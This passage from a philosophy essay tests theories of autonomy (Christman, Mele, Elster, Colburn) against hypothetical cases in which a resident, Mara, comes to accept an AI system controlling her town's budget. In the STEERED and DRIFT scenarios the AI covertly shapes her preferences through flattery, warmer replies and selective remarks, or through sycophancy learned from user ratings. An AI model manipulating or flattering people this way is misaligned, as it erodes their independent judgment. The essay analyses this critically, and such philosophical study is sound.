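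Christman's earlier essay offers some defence of a hypothetical test. Christman agrees that a mere capacity to reflect is too weak, and denies that a person is autonomous if she never uses that capacity and has traits that would appal her if she did. But he also suggests that actually re-examining her commitments can weaken them. He compares this to a long marriage in which one partner announces that she has been reconsidering the relationship and has decided to stay, which may well shake the other. Schnieder finds the comparison uneven, because a desire, unlike a spouse, can't be hurt by being questioned.

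Christman's other example is stronger. The hero of Thomas Hardy's novel *Jude the Obscure* is in love with his cousin Sue. When he reflects on his feelings, he tells himself that he feels only a friend's concern, since he is married and she is family. His cold sweats at the thought of losing her are a better guide to what he wants than his considered opinion.

These cases show that reflection is sometimes harmful and sometimes mistaken, but not that a person could do without it. Christman could concede that an autonomous person must reflect on some of her commitments at some time, and still deny that she must have reflected on the one in question. He would have to strengthen his second condition slightly, to require that she sometimes use her capacity for reflection. This would meet the reviewer's complaint about a life spent in dogmatic slumber, but it would make little difference to Mara,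 who has presumably thought hard about something in her life.

The reviewer's other objection is more serious for a case like hers. If a preference is authentic because of what its holder *would* feel, other people can try to predict that without consulting her. The operator in STEERED could commission a study predicting that residents wouldn't mind the tuning, then cite it as proof that their contentment was their own. This is hard to reconcile with Christman's insistence that people should speak for themselves in politics. According to the reviewer, we have reason to defer to what people say about their own values only if they have actually thought about those values.

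Christman had earlier distinguished two grounds for such deference. The first is that a person might know herself best, which he doubts because people often misjudge their own motives. The second is that nobody else can take up a commitment for her, which holds even if she knows herself poorly. This second ground is a good reason to let Mara speak, but it also weakens the imagined test. If there is no settled fact about her values apart from her own grasp of them, there may be no settled fact about how she would react to news she has never heard.

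Christman conceded in 1993 that hypothetical conditions are "notoriously problematic", because any number of accidental factors could affect what someone would have done. His later requirement of varied conditions reduces the role of accident, but it doesn't settle whose standards the imagined Mara would use, which is Quante's worry. If she uses her own, she may not feel alienated even where an observer would think she should. If she uses standards that people in general find reasonable, the test is no longer about her in particular, as it was meant to be.

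In practice, someone could tell the residents how the system works and see how they react. Their reactions would be much better evidence than any forecast, although they would be evidence about people who already knew how the system works.

### Specifying what distorts reflection

In 1991 Christman criticised a similar proposal by Robert Young, on which a desire is autonomous if a person still identifies with it once she becomes aware of how she was socialised. Christman objected that conditioning could be strong enough that she would still identify with the desire even after she learned its source. His own test has the same weakness unless its last condition, that her reflection be undistorted, removes it.

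Christman's examples of distorting factors include drugs that prevent concentration, hypnosis, torture, intimidation that stops a person from considering other ideas, and an education that leaves almost no opportunity to raise questions. Most of these are easy to accept. But according to Schnieder, Christman also says that the reflection must be free of "constriction, pathology, or manipulation". Including manipulation is a problem because in 1991 he had presented the theory as a way to tell manipulation from the normal development of preferences. We can't use Mara's reaction to identify manipulative influences if we must already know which influences are manipulative before we can trust it.

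Christman's partial answer is that the factors must be ones that "we know independently" distort introspection. This works for drugs and exhaustion, since psychologists can measure their effects on attention or memory without taking a view on autonomy. It works less well for upbringing. Schnieder argues that without some shared idea of what a decent life involves, nobody can say what distinguishes being brought up in a sect from being brought up in an established religious community. Christman does not want to rely on any such idea, because he thinks a theory of autonomy should leave room for people with traditional or even authoritarian values.

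Christman suggests a more formal criterion, under which a factor is distorting if it guarantees a particular result. Suppose that Mara's conversations had left her unable to hear any criticism of the system without feeling soothed. She would then accept her preference whatever she learned about its history, so we would learn nothing from her acceptance. The criterion is useful and doesn't presuppose a theory of autonomy, but it is too broad. A mother asked to reconsider her love for her child would also give the same answer whatever she learned, and we wouldn't conclude that something had distorted her thinking. The difference seems to depend on why the answer is fixed, which the formal criterion doesn't cover.

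Ordinary reflection can be distorted too. Christman cites research on cognitive dissonance showing that people tend to accept ideas that fit their picture of themselves and resist ideas that upset it, whatever the evidence. They also tend to credit themselves for good outcomes and blame circumstances for bad ones. If a woman who thinks of herself as independent learns that an operator engineered her contentment, she has a motive to decide that she would have come to it anyway. Christman acknowledges that his condition needs refining for this reason, and replies that reflection doesn't have to be accurate to count, since the test is "purely subjective". This allows most people to count as autonomous, but it also means that Mara could pass the test through ordinary wishful thinking.

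Quante proposes that we give up on a complete list and presume people to be autonomous unless somebody produces a specific reason for doubt. This is mostly how courts and doctors treat adults, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to dismiss Mara's contentment. A leaked memo about the tuning would be such a reason. But as long as the operator kept the tuning secret, the presumption would protect its effects on Mara as well as her standing as an autonomous person.

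### The person who shrugs

Suppose Mara learns everything about the tuning and says it was wrong, but is happy with how she turned out. By Christman's standard, her preference is her own. He makes the same point about a restrictive upbringing. A person can think her parents were too strict and still accept her character, because they weren't so strict that she wants to disown it.

This is easier to accept about the piano than about the budget. The pianist has reasons for valuing music that don't depend on his teacher, and he can consult them. If Mara can say something similar, perhaps that the roads are as good as ever and she now sees more of her grandchildren, her shrug expresses a judgment. It could also express fatigue, or a suspicion that objecting would be pointless. Resignation of this sort passes Christman's test, as it passed Frankfurt's. Quante points out that someone who examines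 a trait can also find it unimportant or leave the verdict open. Christman's test treats all these attitudes alike because none of them is a rejection.

Still, if Mara learns the facts, shrugs and keeps her preference, it no longer depends on the operator's secret, because she has had the chance to drop it and declined. But this argument applies only if she has actually been told. If she merely would shrug, she has not yet kept the preference knowing the facts, and only the operator knows why she is content.

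### What Mara would feel on learning the truth

In ARGUED, Mara would learn almost nothing new from an exact account of how her preference arose. She remembers checking the reasons, and nothing in that history would make her feel alienated from the preference, so it is her own on both versions of Christman's test.

In STEERED, she would learn that the operator had deliberately used years of friendly conversation to make her content. If she concludes that the woman who used to stand up at every meeting would never have tolerated this, and she can't fit her contentment into any account of her life that she could accept, then it isn't hers. If she is furious with the operator but likes her evenings as much as before, it is. The 1991 conditions would have excluded the preference either way, because the earlier Mara would have resisted. By replacing resistance with present reflection, Christman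 transferred the decision from the person who had the old preference to the person who has the new one. The cases of the believer and the pianist require that change, but in Mara's case it gives the decision to someone the operator has had years to influence.

In DRIFT, she would have nobody to be furious with, because nobody intended to shape her preference. She would learn that the system had confirmed her relief because people rate that kind of answer highly, regardless of whether the relief was reasonable. Some people would mind this less than a deliberate plan. Others might feel as they would on discovering that a friend had agreed with them for years only to be liked. Christman's test has an advantage here because it can be applied using her reaction alone, without deciding whether unintended shaping counts as manipulation.

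Her reaction could depend on the wording, though. "The system learned which answers residents found helpful" and "the system learned to flatter residents" might both be consistent with the accepted evidence about DRIFT, and she might be calm about the first and upset by the second. Christman requires an adequate description, but more than one description can be adequate. Reflection under varied conditions would presumably include hearing both descriptions. If her attitude changed with the wording, it would lack the stability he requires, and it would be hard to say whether the preference was her own or alien to her.

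In SHRUNKEN, Mara probably knows most of the facts already and might be wrong only about their order. She may remember getting bored with the meetings before they became pointless, when in fact they became pointless first. Learning this might not trouble her, just as a man who stops wanting to play football after his knee gives out needn't feel that somebody else's preference has replaced his own. Or she might decide that she had given up and told herself that her tastes had changed. But if she rejected her contentment, she would start to miss something she can't have back. This gives her a strong motive to accept the preference whether or not it is hers, so the absence of alienation is weaker evidence here than in ARGUED.

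Christman's test gives its most awkward result when we add a neighbour, Tomas, to STEERED. Like Mara, he used to speak at the meetings, had the same conversations with the same tuned system, and became content at the same rate. Both now learn the truth. Mara, who has always prided herself on making up her own mind, is disgusted. Tomas has always judged arrangements by how they turn out, and he says the budget is fine. If each reaction is stable and undistorted, Christman must conclude that Tomas's preference is his own and Mara's isn't, although the operator did the same thing to both.

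Christman would probably accept this. He thinks authenticity depends on how a person relates to a trait given its origin, and two people who had the same strict upbringing can reasonably differ over whether to disown the traits it gave them. The same cause can therefore produce an authentic preference in one person and an alien one in another. So although his theory considers the past, it doesn't make authenticity depend on the cause alone, the way sunburn does in McKenna's comparison.

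That may be right about ownership, but most people would say that the operator interfered with both residents' autonomy, and that Tomas's easygoing temperament merely stopped him from minding. Christman can condemn the operator for deceiving them both, but he can't say that the tuning itself made Tomas's preference any less his own. People who expect little consideration from others also pass the test more easily, since they are less likely to object when they learn that they received none. And the operator could get Mara to pass too by first making her outlook more like Tomas's, so gradually that no step repelled her.

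## Mele's test: whether a value was installed past a person's capacity to judge it

Christman's test yields different results for Mara and Tomas because they react differently to the same news. Alfred Mele, a philosopher who works on self-control and free will, would look instead at what happened to each resident's capacity for judgment while the new preference was forming. If the system bypassed that capacity in both of them, and neither can now give up the preference, then Tomas's preference is no more his own than Mara's, even though his easygoing temperament leaves him content with it.

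### Ann and Beth

Mele's best-known case, which McKenna quotes at length, concerns two equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth ranks many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over years of careful thought, and she is confident that long days in the office would ruin the life she has. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When ordinary persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive, and they conclude that the cause is how she ranks her values. A team of brainwashers then secretly gives Beth the same ranking and erases whatever competed with it.

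Beth notices that she enjoys philosophy more and her social life less. She guesses that her old life had gone stale without her realizing it. When she reflects on her new values, she finds that they support a life of philosophical work, and she embraces that life wholeheartedly. Mele thinks that Ann governs herself and that Beth, to a significant extent, doesn't. Since their minds are now alike in the relevant respects, he concludes that the difference lies in how they came to be that way.

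Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, thinks such cases also count against Christman's later theory, since Beth would judge any news about the dean by her implanted values. He also considers whether Beth must have some present defect, such as an inability to examine her new values. The brainwashers don't have to remove that ability, because they can make the new values so central that she judges the rest of her life by them and seldom examines them.

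### Bypassing and shedding

By a *value* Mele means something quite ordinary. A person values a thing if she is motivated toward it and believes it to be good. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995) he describes one way in which a value can fail to be authentically a person's own. As Weimer reports it, a person is "compelled", in a technical sense, to have a value if:

- she came to have it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life;
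- the bypassing has left her practically unable to shed it;
- she did not arrange or carry out the bypassing herself;
- she has no other attitudes, past or present, that would support her identifying with it, not counting any that are themselves unsheddable results of bypassing she didn't ask for.

The relevant capacities may be fairly modest. They include assessing and revising one's values and identifying with some of them after informed, critical reflection. A person is practically unable to shed a value when her psychology prevents her from creating the conditions in which she could shed it, and those conditions won't arise unless she creates them.

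Talbert points out that on Mele's view, a value implanted by bypassing a person's judgment need not undermine autonomy if the person can get rid of it. Being unable to get rid of a value doesn't by itself make it inauthentic either. A devoted father may be unable to stop caring about his children, and Martin Luther supposedly said that he could do no other than protest. McKenna suspects that most people's values are unsheddable at any given moment, since he could not decide right now to care less about his wife's welfare. If that made them inauthentic, very little of what people care about would be their own.

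The 1995 condition doesn't cover everything that autonomy requires. Mele distinguishes between developing a desire autonomously, continuing to possess it autonomously, and being autonomous when acting on it. His example is Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful thought to make herself a heroin addict to study the experience. She later judges that the experiment is too dangerous but finds that she can't stop. She developed the craving autonomously but no longer possesses it autonomously. In 1993 Mele proposed that a person possesses a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge it best to do so. Weimer notes that the later theory omits this requirement, so it doesn't disqualify Alice's craving, because she used her capacities to acquire it and nothing bypassed them.

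Weimer wants to restore and strengthen the requirement. He imagines another addict, with exceptional willpower and access to good treatment, who could quit if she decided to. But the drug keeps her from seriously considering whether to quit. If she tried, she would either lose her concentration or conclude, irrationally, that she had everything under control. Weimer therefore holds that a value is autonomous only if the person is disposed and able to review it rationally when unexpected or disturbing evidence calls for it, and can shed the value if it fails the review. Without such evidence, she may leave it unexamined for years. Luther meets this standard if he could have taken seriously proof that a rebellious translator had forged the passages he relied on.

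Mele's 1993 proposal about acting on a desire was roughly that a person must be able both to act on it and to refrain. If she can do only one, she must not have judged it best to do the other. Mara can leave the budget to the system but can't take it back. As long as she is content, she doesn't judge that she should take it back, so she satisfies the proposal. If she came to want the meetings back, she would stop satisfying it, even though her powers hadn't changed.

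### Positive conditions and people without a past

Mele's historical condition is negative, since it rules out one kind of past and doesn't require any other. Fischer and Ravizza defend a positive condition, though for moral responsibility rather than autonomy. They think a person is responsible for an action only if she has made the mechanism that produces it, such as ordinary deliberation, her own. She does this by taking responsibility for the mechanism, which requires her to see that her choices affect the world and to accept that other people can fairly resent or praise her for them. She must also have reached these beliefs in an appropriate way from her own evidence, so she can't have got them from a brainwasher.

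The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *State of the Art*, a survey of recent theories of free will, raises two doubts about this. It would let a person escape responsibility by refusing to see herself as responsible, even though that refusal is often part of what we blame her for. And a manipulator might be able to artificially reproduce whatever way of acquiring the beliefs turns out to be appropriate.

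Mele avoids positive conditions for a different reason. Any such condition implies that nobody could be responsible for the first thing they ever did. In *Moral Responsibility*, Mele (2025) tests that implication on imaginary adults who come into existence all at once. One of them, Athena, appears by magic with a full set of beliefs, desires and values, and can shed any of them instantly. If she keeps them, they seem to be autonomously hers, even though she has no past.

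Mele doesn't insist that Athena is possible. The philosopher Donald Davidson would say that a creature with her origins has no thoughts. So Mele also describes *minutelings*. Technicians grow a cloned human body, keep it unconscious for years, and then give it a psychological profile copied from a real person, including apparent memories. The minuteling is conscious for at most a minute, during which it has to make a morally significant decision. Mele doesn't know whether it is responsible for that decision. With a negative condition, he doesn't need to know, because the minuteling has no earlier values that anyone could have overridden.

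His 2025 paper restates the negative condition for responsibility. A person is not morally responsible for an action if four things are true:

- for years, her values ruled out her even wanting to do such a thing;
- she was morally responsible for having those values;
- very recently, manipulators suddenly and radically changed them, without her consent and through no fault of hers, so that the action attracted her;
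- because of this she either can't help doing it, in the way that Luther couldn't help protesting, or can refrain only by drawing on implanted values radically unlike her old ones.

Adding that she must have acted at least once before would turn this into a positive condition, but Mele thinks the addition would tell us little about responsibility. He also doubts that it matters how people come to see themselves as responsible. Phil, a kind man who often spends weekends building houses for charity, believes on philosophical grounds that nobody deserves praise or blame. One night surgeons implant the opposite belief. The next morning he goes to the building site as usual, and this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Most people would probably agree with him, even though the belief didn't come from his own experience.

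The restated condition is much narrower than the one from 1995. It concerns praise and blame for actions that follow a sudden reversal, whereas the 1995 condition concerns whether a value is authentically one's own, however long the value took to acquire. Mele uses both conditions to describe what disqualifies a person, so escaping either one doesn't show that someone is autonomous or responsible.

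### The case for ignoring how Beth got her values

McKenna uses an instant agent to argue for the opposite conclusion. A god creates Suzie Instant as a healthy thirty-year-old. She remembers a childhood that never happened and is proud of values that she wrongly believes she worked hard to acquire. She can't shed these values at will, but she can act against them, resist temptation and respond to reasons. Assuming that free will is compatible with determinism, McKenna sees no clear reason to deny that Suzie acts freely when she acts on one of these values.

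The same god also creates Suzie Normal, as a fertilized egg. She grows up in the usual way and at thirty is exactly like Suzie Instant. It would be odd to call only Suzie Normal free just because her history took thirty years instead of a moment. But we can imagine that Beth is in the same state of mind after the brainwashing. (McKenna stipulates that Beth could still act otherwise, which isn't how Mele understands his own case.) If Suzie Instant is free because of her present state, then so is Beth.

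Mele can give the obvious answer that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities, while Suzie had none to bypass before she existed. McKenna asks in reply why bypassing matters. He describes a variant of Ann who passively absorbed her values from her parents, two obsessive professors, and never questioned those values. She satisfies the negative condition as well as the original Ann does. If brainwashers replaced her values, she would lose nothing she had worked for, but McKenna suggests that she would lose the opportunity to form values of her own. Suzie Instant never had that opportunity. If that opportunity is why bypassing matters, the negative condition depends on a positive one, and Suzie fails along with Beth.

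This doesn't seem decisive. A man whose savings were stolen may be no poorer than a man who never had any, but only the first was robbed. McKenna's argument works if what matters is having had the opportunity to assess one's values, but Mele can reply that what matters is whether the process bypassed a capacity for judgment the person already had. McKenna finds the positive condition appealing, but he worries that many people have never had much chance to assess their values, or have had to do so knowing very little. He doesn't commit to either side.

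McKenna also offers several explanations of why Beth seems less responsible than Ann. Ann is responsible for having become the person she is, as well as for what she does, so she is responsible for more. The dean has wronged Beth, which may be a reason to go easy on her. And if we imagine dealing with Beth ourselves, say after she has insulted our child or cheated us out of money, resentment no longer seems out of place. Mele sometimes imagines that the brainwashers restore the victim's old values immediately after she has done something terrible. McKenna agrees that blaming her then would be pointless, but he notes that blaming someone who has just died would be pointless too, even though that person could still have deserved it.

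Talbert defends a similar view about blame. He accepts that some brainwashing excuses people. In *The Manchurian Candidate*, captors make soldiers act in ways that bypass the soldiers' values and judgment, so what they do doesn't express their attitudes toward anyone. Beth's new values, by contrast, guide her the way values normally guide people. Suppose she deliberately injures Ann to hold back Ann's research. Talbert argues that telling Ann not to blame Beth means asking her to treat a deliberate injury like an accident or an attack by a wild animal. He also finds it implausible that Beth could live for ten years after the brainwashing without deserving praise or blame for anything. Giving her time to reconsider wouldn't help, because the implanted values would affect her reconsideration too.

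Talbert's last argument concerns Chuck, a fictional murderer in one of Mele's examples. As a young man, Chuck sometimes felt guilty about torturing animals, and he deliberately trained himself not to. Mele considers him responsible for his values because he helped to form them. Talbert objects that only someone already attracted to cruelty would have undertaken such training, and Chuck didn't choose that attraction. Aristotle's account of character faced the same objection.

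The objection is weaker against a negative condition, which doesn't require Ann or Chuck to have chosen the values they started with. Talbert and McKenna are also mainly arguing about blame. Talbert acknowledges that autonomy is a separable question, and McKenna, following the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, allows that the dean violated Beth's autonomy in one sense. Mele's 1995 condition is more relevant to Mara's case than the 2025 one, because the question about her isn't whether to blame her.

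### Indoctrination that works through reasoning

The brainwashers never had to convince Beth of anything, but the AI system in STEERED talks to Mara in sentences she understands and can dispute. Mirja Pérez de Calleja argues in *Autonomy and Indoctrination* (2019) that subtle indoctrination works through a person's reasoning, and that the main theories of autonomy therefore do not account for it. She proposes adding a condition on emotions.

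Emotions could matter in Mara's case. Suppose the system is always polite but becomes slightly warmer whenever she leans toward letting the meetings go. After a few hundred conversations, she might find it faintly unpleasant to think about what the town has lost, and start to change the subject before she has thought it through. She could still follow every argument and spot a bad one, but some arguments would no longer occur to her. Under a condition on emotions, her reasoning could count as less than autonomous if fear, shame or a wish for approval determined which considerations she could bear to think about.

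Such a condition would have to leave room for the emotions that help people reason well. Young Chuck's guilt about torturing animals was a good reason to stop, and it is no sign of indoctrination that most parents can't calmly consider abandoning their children. If we said that an emotion is suspect only when somebody or something trained it into the person for purposes unrelated to the question at hand, the condition would concern the emotion's history, and we would have to ask whether that training bypassed their judgment.

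### What the conversations bypassed

In ARGUED, Mara checked the reasons on both sides and used the capacities Mele lists. Her preference is therefore not compelled, even if she is so convinced that she couldn't go back to her old view.

SHRUNKEN also escapes the condition, though less clearly. Mara may never have made a judgment about the meetings, since her interest faded once they stopped affecting the budget. Mele's condition is about acquiring values, and the main change in Mara was the loss of one. To the extent that she did acquire a liking for the new system, she let her surroundings form it, much as McKenna's variant of Ann did with her love of philosophy. Mara may want the meetings again only if they get their power back, which she can't bring about. But that obstacle is in the town, and Mele's notion of an unsheddable value concerns obstacles in a person's own psychology.

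STEERED is harder because Mara was using her judgment throughout. If bypassing her capacities required that they play no part at all, as in Beth's case, nothing in STEERED would count as bypassing, which seems too generous to the operator. A compliment is not evidence about budgets, so to the extent that flattery changed Mara's mind, it did so without giving her anything relevant to assess. The selection of remarks is harder to classify. She could assess each remark she heard, but not the remarks that the tuning had made less likely, and Mele's list of capacities includes *informed* reflection. But teachers, friends and newspapers also select what they say, and we don't usually think that they bypass anyone's judgment. The tuning differs from most of these because Mara didn't know about it and so couldn't make allowances for it, as she might with a newspaper whose politics she knew.

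Most plausibly, Mara's judgment played some part in her becoming content, but was also partly bypassed. Mele's condition has no threshold for how much bypassing is too much. One could ask whether she would have become content without the flattery and hidden selection, but the transcripts alone wouldn't be enough to tell.

Even if the system did bypass her judgment, the preference is compelled only if she can't shed it. She could try to shed it by no longer talking to the system, looking up the people she used to argue with, and seeing whether her old interest revived. But she may be like Weimer's second addict, who could quit but would never seriously consider it. Suppose a memo about the tuning leaked. If Mara would read it and think again, she has the kind of control over her preference that Weimer requires. She probably lacks that control if she would instead paste the memo into a conversation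 with the system and accept whatever explanation came back. We can't tell which she would do from the fact that she is content now.

The operator could also appeal to the last clause of Mele's condition, which says that a value isn't compelled if the person has, or once had, other attitudes that would support her identifying with it. Mele must mean that these attitudes would support the value on balance. If any supporting attitude were enough, Beth's new value wouldn't count as compelled in his own example, because she was a philosopher before the dean interfered and presumably already valued philosophy to some extent. Mara presumably always liked a free evening, but she used to put the meetings first, so her old attitudes wouldn't support the new value on balance.

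But an operator who worked slowly could satisfy even this stricter reading. Mele excludes supporting attitudes only if they are themselves unsheddable results of bypassing. Mara might have come to think in the third year that the meetings ran too long, and in the fifth that a smaller committee might do just as well. She could have dropped either opinion at the time, so both would count as genuine support for the contentment she reached in the tenth year. Beth's brainwashers, by contrast, changed her whole ranking at once and left her with nothing of her own that favoured the new one. The 2025 condition doesn't rule out Mara's case, because it covers only sudden and very recent changes.

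DRIFT raises the same questions about bypassing and shedding, and the fact that nobody intended the result makes no difference under the 1995 condition. Mara does have a somewhat better claim to her preference in DRIFT than in STEERED, but for a different reason. Even before the system began to confirm the feeling, she felt some relief at not having to decide, so at least one of the attitudes that support her contentment did not come from the conversations. But her contentment also depends on that relief outweighing what the meetings meant to her. If it came to do so only because the system kept agreeing with her, the weight she gives it may not be her own, even though the relief is.

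## Preferences that adapt to shrinking options

Mele's condition hardly applies to someone who loses a value, as Mara does in SHRUNKEN once the meetings no longer affect the budget. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, wrote about losses like hers in *Sour Grapes*. He calls a preference *adaptive* when it has changed to fit what a person believes she can get. The fox in the fable sensibly gives up on the grapes he can't reach, but he also stops wanting them.

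### A change behind the fox's back

Elster's essay *Sour Grapes – Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants* (1982), which came out a year before the book, describes the process in more detail. Wanting many things you can't have is hard to live with. Something like a drive reduces the tension by changing the wants. The person neither chooses the change nor sees it happening, and Elster says it takes place "behind my back".

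Elster models his account on the psychologist Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, on which people adjust their attitudes to remove an uncomfortable mismatch. In the best-known experiment, described in *Self-Management* (Bovens 2021), Festinger and James Merrill Carlsmith gave people a boring task and then had them tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. Those who were paid badly were more likely to say afterwards that the task was enjoyable than those who were paid well, who could tell themselves that they had said it for the money. The experiment supports Elster only indirectly, because the participants were adjusting to something they had said, not to the loss of an option.

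People's preferences can adapt to shrinking options without anyone wanting them to. Rulers benefit when their subjects want little, but Elster, following the historian Paul Veyne, denies that this benefit explains why the subjects want little. The subjects adapt because they would find constant frustration unbearable. So whoever took away the meetings' power in Mara's town may have welcomed her loss of interest without having tried to cause it.

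### Learning, resignation and character planning

People's wants can also come to match their options without this drive, for example through learning. Elster considers a farm worker who is reluctant to move to the city, moves, and comes to prefer it. If he has learned what city life is like, sending him back to the farm won't by itself undo the change, but if he has only adapted, he will probably come to prefer the farm again. Elster admits that this is a rough guide, since some addictions are also irreversible and further learning can reverse what someone learned earlier.

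Elster sometimes uses "habituation and resignation" as another name for adaptation. But a resigned person, in the ordinary sense, still has the want and has only stopped acting on it. A resigned fox still thinks the grapes looked delicious. He is easy to confuse with Elster's fox because both have stopped jumping. Karavolas (2017), in *Adaptive Preference Formation & Autonomy*, even suggests that preferring a situation requires, at a minimum, only that one doesn't protest against it. That seems too weak, because people who have stopped protesting may just be tired, and we can't tell from their silence what they would choose.

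Elster also distinguishes adaptation from wishful thinking, which changes what a person believes about his situation rather than how much he values it. Someone who misses a promotion is thinking wishfully if he decides that his superiors fear his ability, and adapting his preferences if he decides that the top job isn't worth having. By this standard, the fox in La Fontaine's version of the fable isn't a pure case of adaptation, because he thinks the grapes are unripe and could still like ripe ones as much as ever.

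Finally, a person may notice that she is frustrated, understand why, and deliberately change what she wants. Elster calls this *character planning*, associates it with the Stoics and Buddhists, and regards it as compatible with autonomy. Its results often differ from those of adaptation. A man in a mediocre marriage who adapts will dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, whereas one who plans will learn to appreciate his wife's good points. Adaptation also tends to overshoot, leaving people meeker than their circumstances require. But these are only tendencies, and Elster thinks that to tell the two apart, one generally has to look at how the want was formed.

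### The freedom to do otherwise

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin objected to defining freedom as being able to do what one wants, because someone could then make people freer by conditioning them to lose the desires he had decided not to satisfy. Elster replies that freedom is being able to do what one *autonomously* wants. He admits that he can't say in general which wants are autonomous, but he proposes a way to rule out adaptive ones. If a person wants to do something, is free to do it, and knows that she is also free not to do it, then necessity can't have shaped her want.

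Elster says that a want that passes the test might still come from some other disreputable process. STEERED could pass, for instance, if Mara became content while the meetings still had their power, because the town had not yet taken anything away from her. Failing the test doesn't show that a want is adaptive. A devout woman in a country that compels worship isn't free to stay away, but she might well go even if she were. Elster suggests a weaker kind of evidence for such cases. If she wants plenty of other things she can't have, her wants don't generally follow her options, which is some reason to trust her desire to worship.

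In SHRUNKEN, the result depends on how we describe what Mara wants. If she wants to stay at home on meeting nights, she is free to do otherwise, because the hall is open and anyone may speak. If she wants to leave the budget to the system, she is not free to do otherwise, because nothing she says in the hall will change the budget. Elster mentions the difference between formal freedom and real ability but sets it aside and relies on a rough notion of freedom. In Mara's case, freedom has to mean real ability. Otherwise, a town could make its residents' indifference look autonomous just by keeping the hall open.

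The test also has a timing problem. If the council restored the meetings' powers tomorrow and told everyone, Mara would at once be free to do otherwise, but her indifference might last for months out of habit. Elster would expect it to fade eventually, since he thinks adaptation is reversible, but until it did she would pass the test even though her indifference came from the years when speaking was useless.

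Elster tentatively adds a condition that doesn't depend on what the person is free to do now. Let $P_1$ be someone's strict preferences when one set of options is open to her, and $P_2$ her strict preferences when a different set is open. There should be no two options $x$ and $y$ such that $x\,P_1\,y$ and $y\,P_2\,x$. When her options change, she may become indifferent between things she used to rank, or start to rank things she was indifferent between, but she should not reverse a strict preference. Elster imagines a free man who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, and would rather be free than either. Once inside, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being free, and ranks being a prisoner last. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, and still preferred both to being a guard, Elster would credit him with Stoic self-mastery.

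The condition misses some cases. A person whose drive only made her indifferent would satisfy it, although the process was just as blind.

### Colburn's covertness condition

Elster says that, for his purposes, autonomy is what remains after we remove the desires shaped by certain bad mechanisms. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that this can't explain why those mechanisms are bad. Elster's remarks about character planning don't explain it either. He calls adaptation causal, but planning has causes too. He says adaptation is unconscious, but so is the way we come to want food and sleep. He says that drives shape adaptive preferences while higher-order preferences guide planning, but a higher-order preference can itself be an adaptation, as when a wife with few options comes to wish that all her desires were obedient.

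Colburn's own argument starts from a definition of autonomy and goes roughly as follows:

1. Autonomy consists in deciding for oneself what is valuable and living in accordance with that decision.
2. To decide for herself, a person must be disposed to endorse her values if she reflects on them, and her reflection must be *independent*, meaning free of factors that would make the decision less her own.
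3. A commitment isn't independent if its explanation is *covert*. An explanation is covert when it is hidden from the person and would no longer be the explanation if it weren't hidden.
4. The explanation of an adaptive preference is always covert. The fox can't go on rejecting the grapes because they are sour if he realises that he thinks so only because he can't reach them.
5. So adaptive preferences undermine autonomy. Character planning doesn't undermine it in this way, since the planner knows what she is doing and why.

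When other people explain why someone is committed to something, they usually cite more or less the reasons she would give herself. Colburn, for example, plays the harp because he thinks playing it well is worthwhile, and his friends would say the same about him. But if a cult brainwashes someone, the true explanation of why she joined doesn't include her own story about seeing the light, so Colburn says we can't call the decision hers.

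He doesn't require people to know where all their values came from. A gifted pianist may devote her life to curing cancer without ever consciously weighing music against medicine. Even if she has never thought about her reasons, they aren't covert, because she could become aware of them and they would still be her reasons.

By this definition, a deliberate plan can use covert means. Someone who has tried and failed to stop wanting something might ask an expert in hidden persuasion to change his desire, and Colburn still counts this as character planning because the decision to do it was open. If Mara had asked the AI system to help her care less about the budget by whatever method worked, Colburn could treat her indifference as planned.

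Bovens's *Sour Grapes and Character Planning* (1992) draws the line between planning and adaptation differently, arguing that only the planner ends up with coherent preferences. As Colburn reports the proposal, a person with sour grapes changes her preference about the particular thing she can't have without reconsidering things of that type, while a planner can adjust her reasons as well. Mara would fit the first description if she dismissed her own town's meetings but still cheered when a neighbouring town fought to keep its council. Colburn sets the proposal aside because of David Zimmerman's objection that it wrongly focuses on the content of preferences and misses important kinds of adaptation. Presumably one such kind occurs when a person adapts so thoroughly that her general opinions change too. Her preferences would then be coherent, but that wouldn't make her better off. Incoherence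 can therefore be a sign of adaptation, but coherence is only weak evidence against it.

Zimmerman (2003), in *Sour Grapes, Self-Abnegation and Character Building*, holds that people can also lose autonomy when they *deliberately* resign themselves to oppressive necessity by getting rid of the desires it frustrates. He contrasts this with building one's character under the guidance of one's own values, though he says it remains unclear what the difference is. Colburn's condition doesn't exclude self-abnegation, because the person does it knowingly. He can therefore say only that avoiding covert influence is necessary for independence, and leave open whether it is enough. Mara might have decided to stop caring about the budget because she had long thought that politics took up too much of her life, or only because caring had begun to hurt. Neither decision involves covert influence, but the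 second owes much less to her values.

### Someone who knows and does not mind

Suppose a person learns that she has adapted and is untroubled by it. Colburn discusses a similar case from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes advertisements for ice cream too briefly for anyone to notice, and the audience comes out wanting ice cream. If they then learn what happened, the desire may survive, but Colburn says its explanation must change. Either they find other reasons for wanting ice cream, or they disown the desire and experience it as an unwelcome craving.

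This leaves out people who neither find a new reason nor disown the desire. Bovens has a friend who always flew from New York to Boston and pitied anyone who took the train. Her company then made her take the train, and a year later she found it quite nice. He describes several ways this could have happened. She may now believe that flying takes six hours door to door, though she used to say four. She may now focus on carbon emissions instead of speed. Or she may simply have got used to the train and come to like it.

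Someone might now tell her that she likes the train only because she can't fly. If she changed her belief about the journey time, and sees that she did so only to feel better, she can't keep holding it on that basis. If she began to think about emissions, she can reply that they are real and that she cares about them, which gives her a reason of her own. If she just grew fond of the train, she can accept the explanation and stay fond of it. The explanation never had to be hidden for her to like the train, so it wasn't covert even before she heard it.

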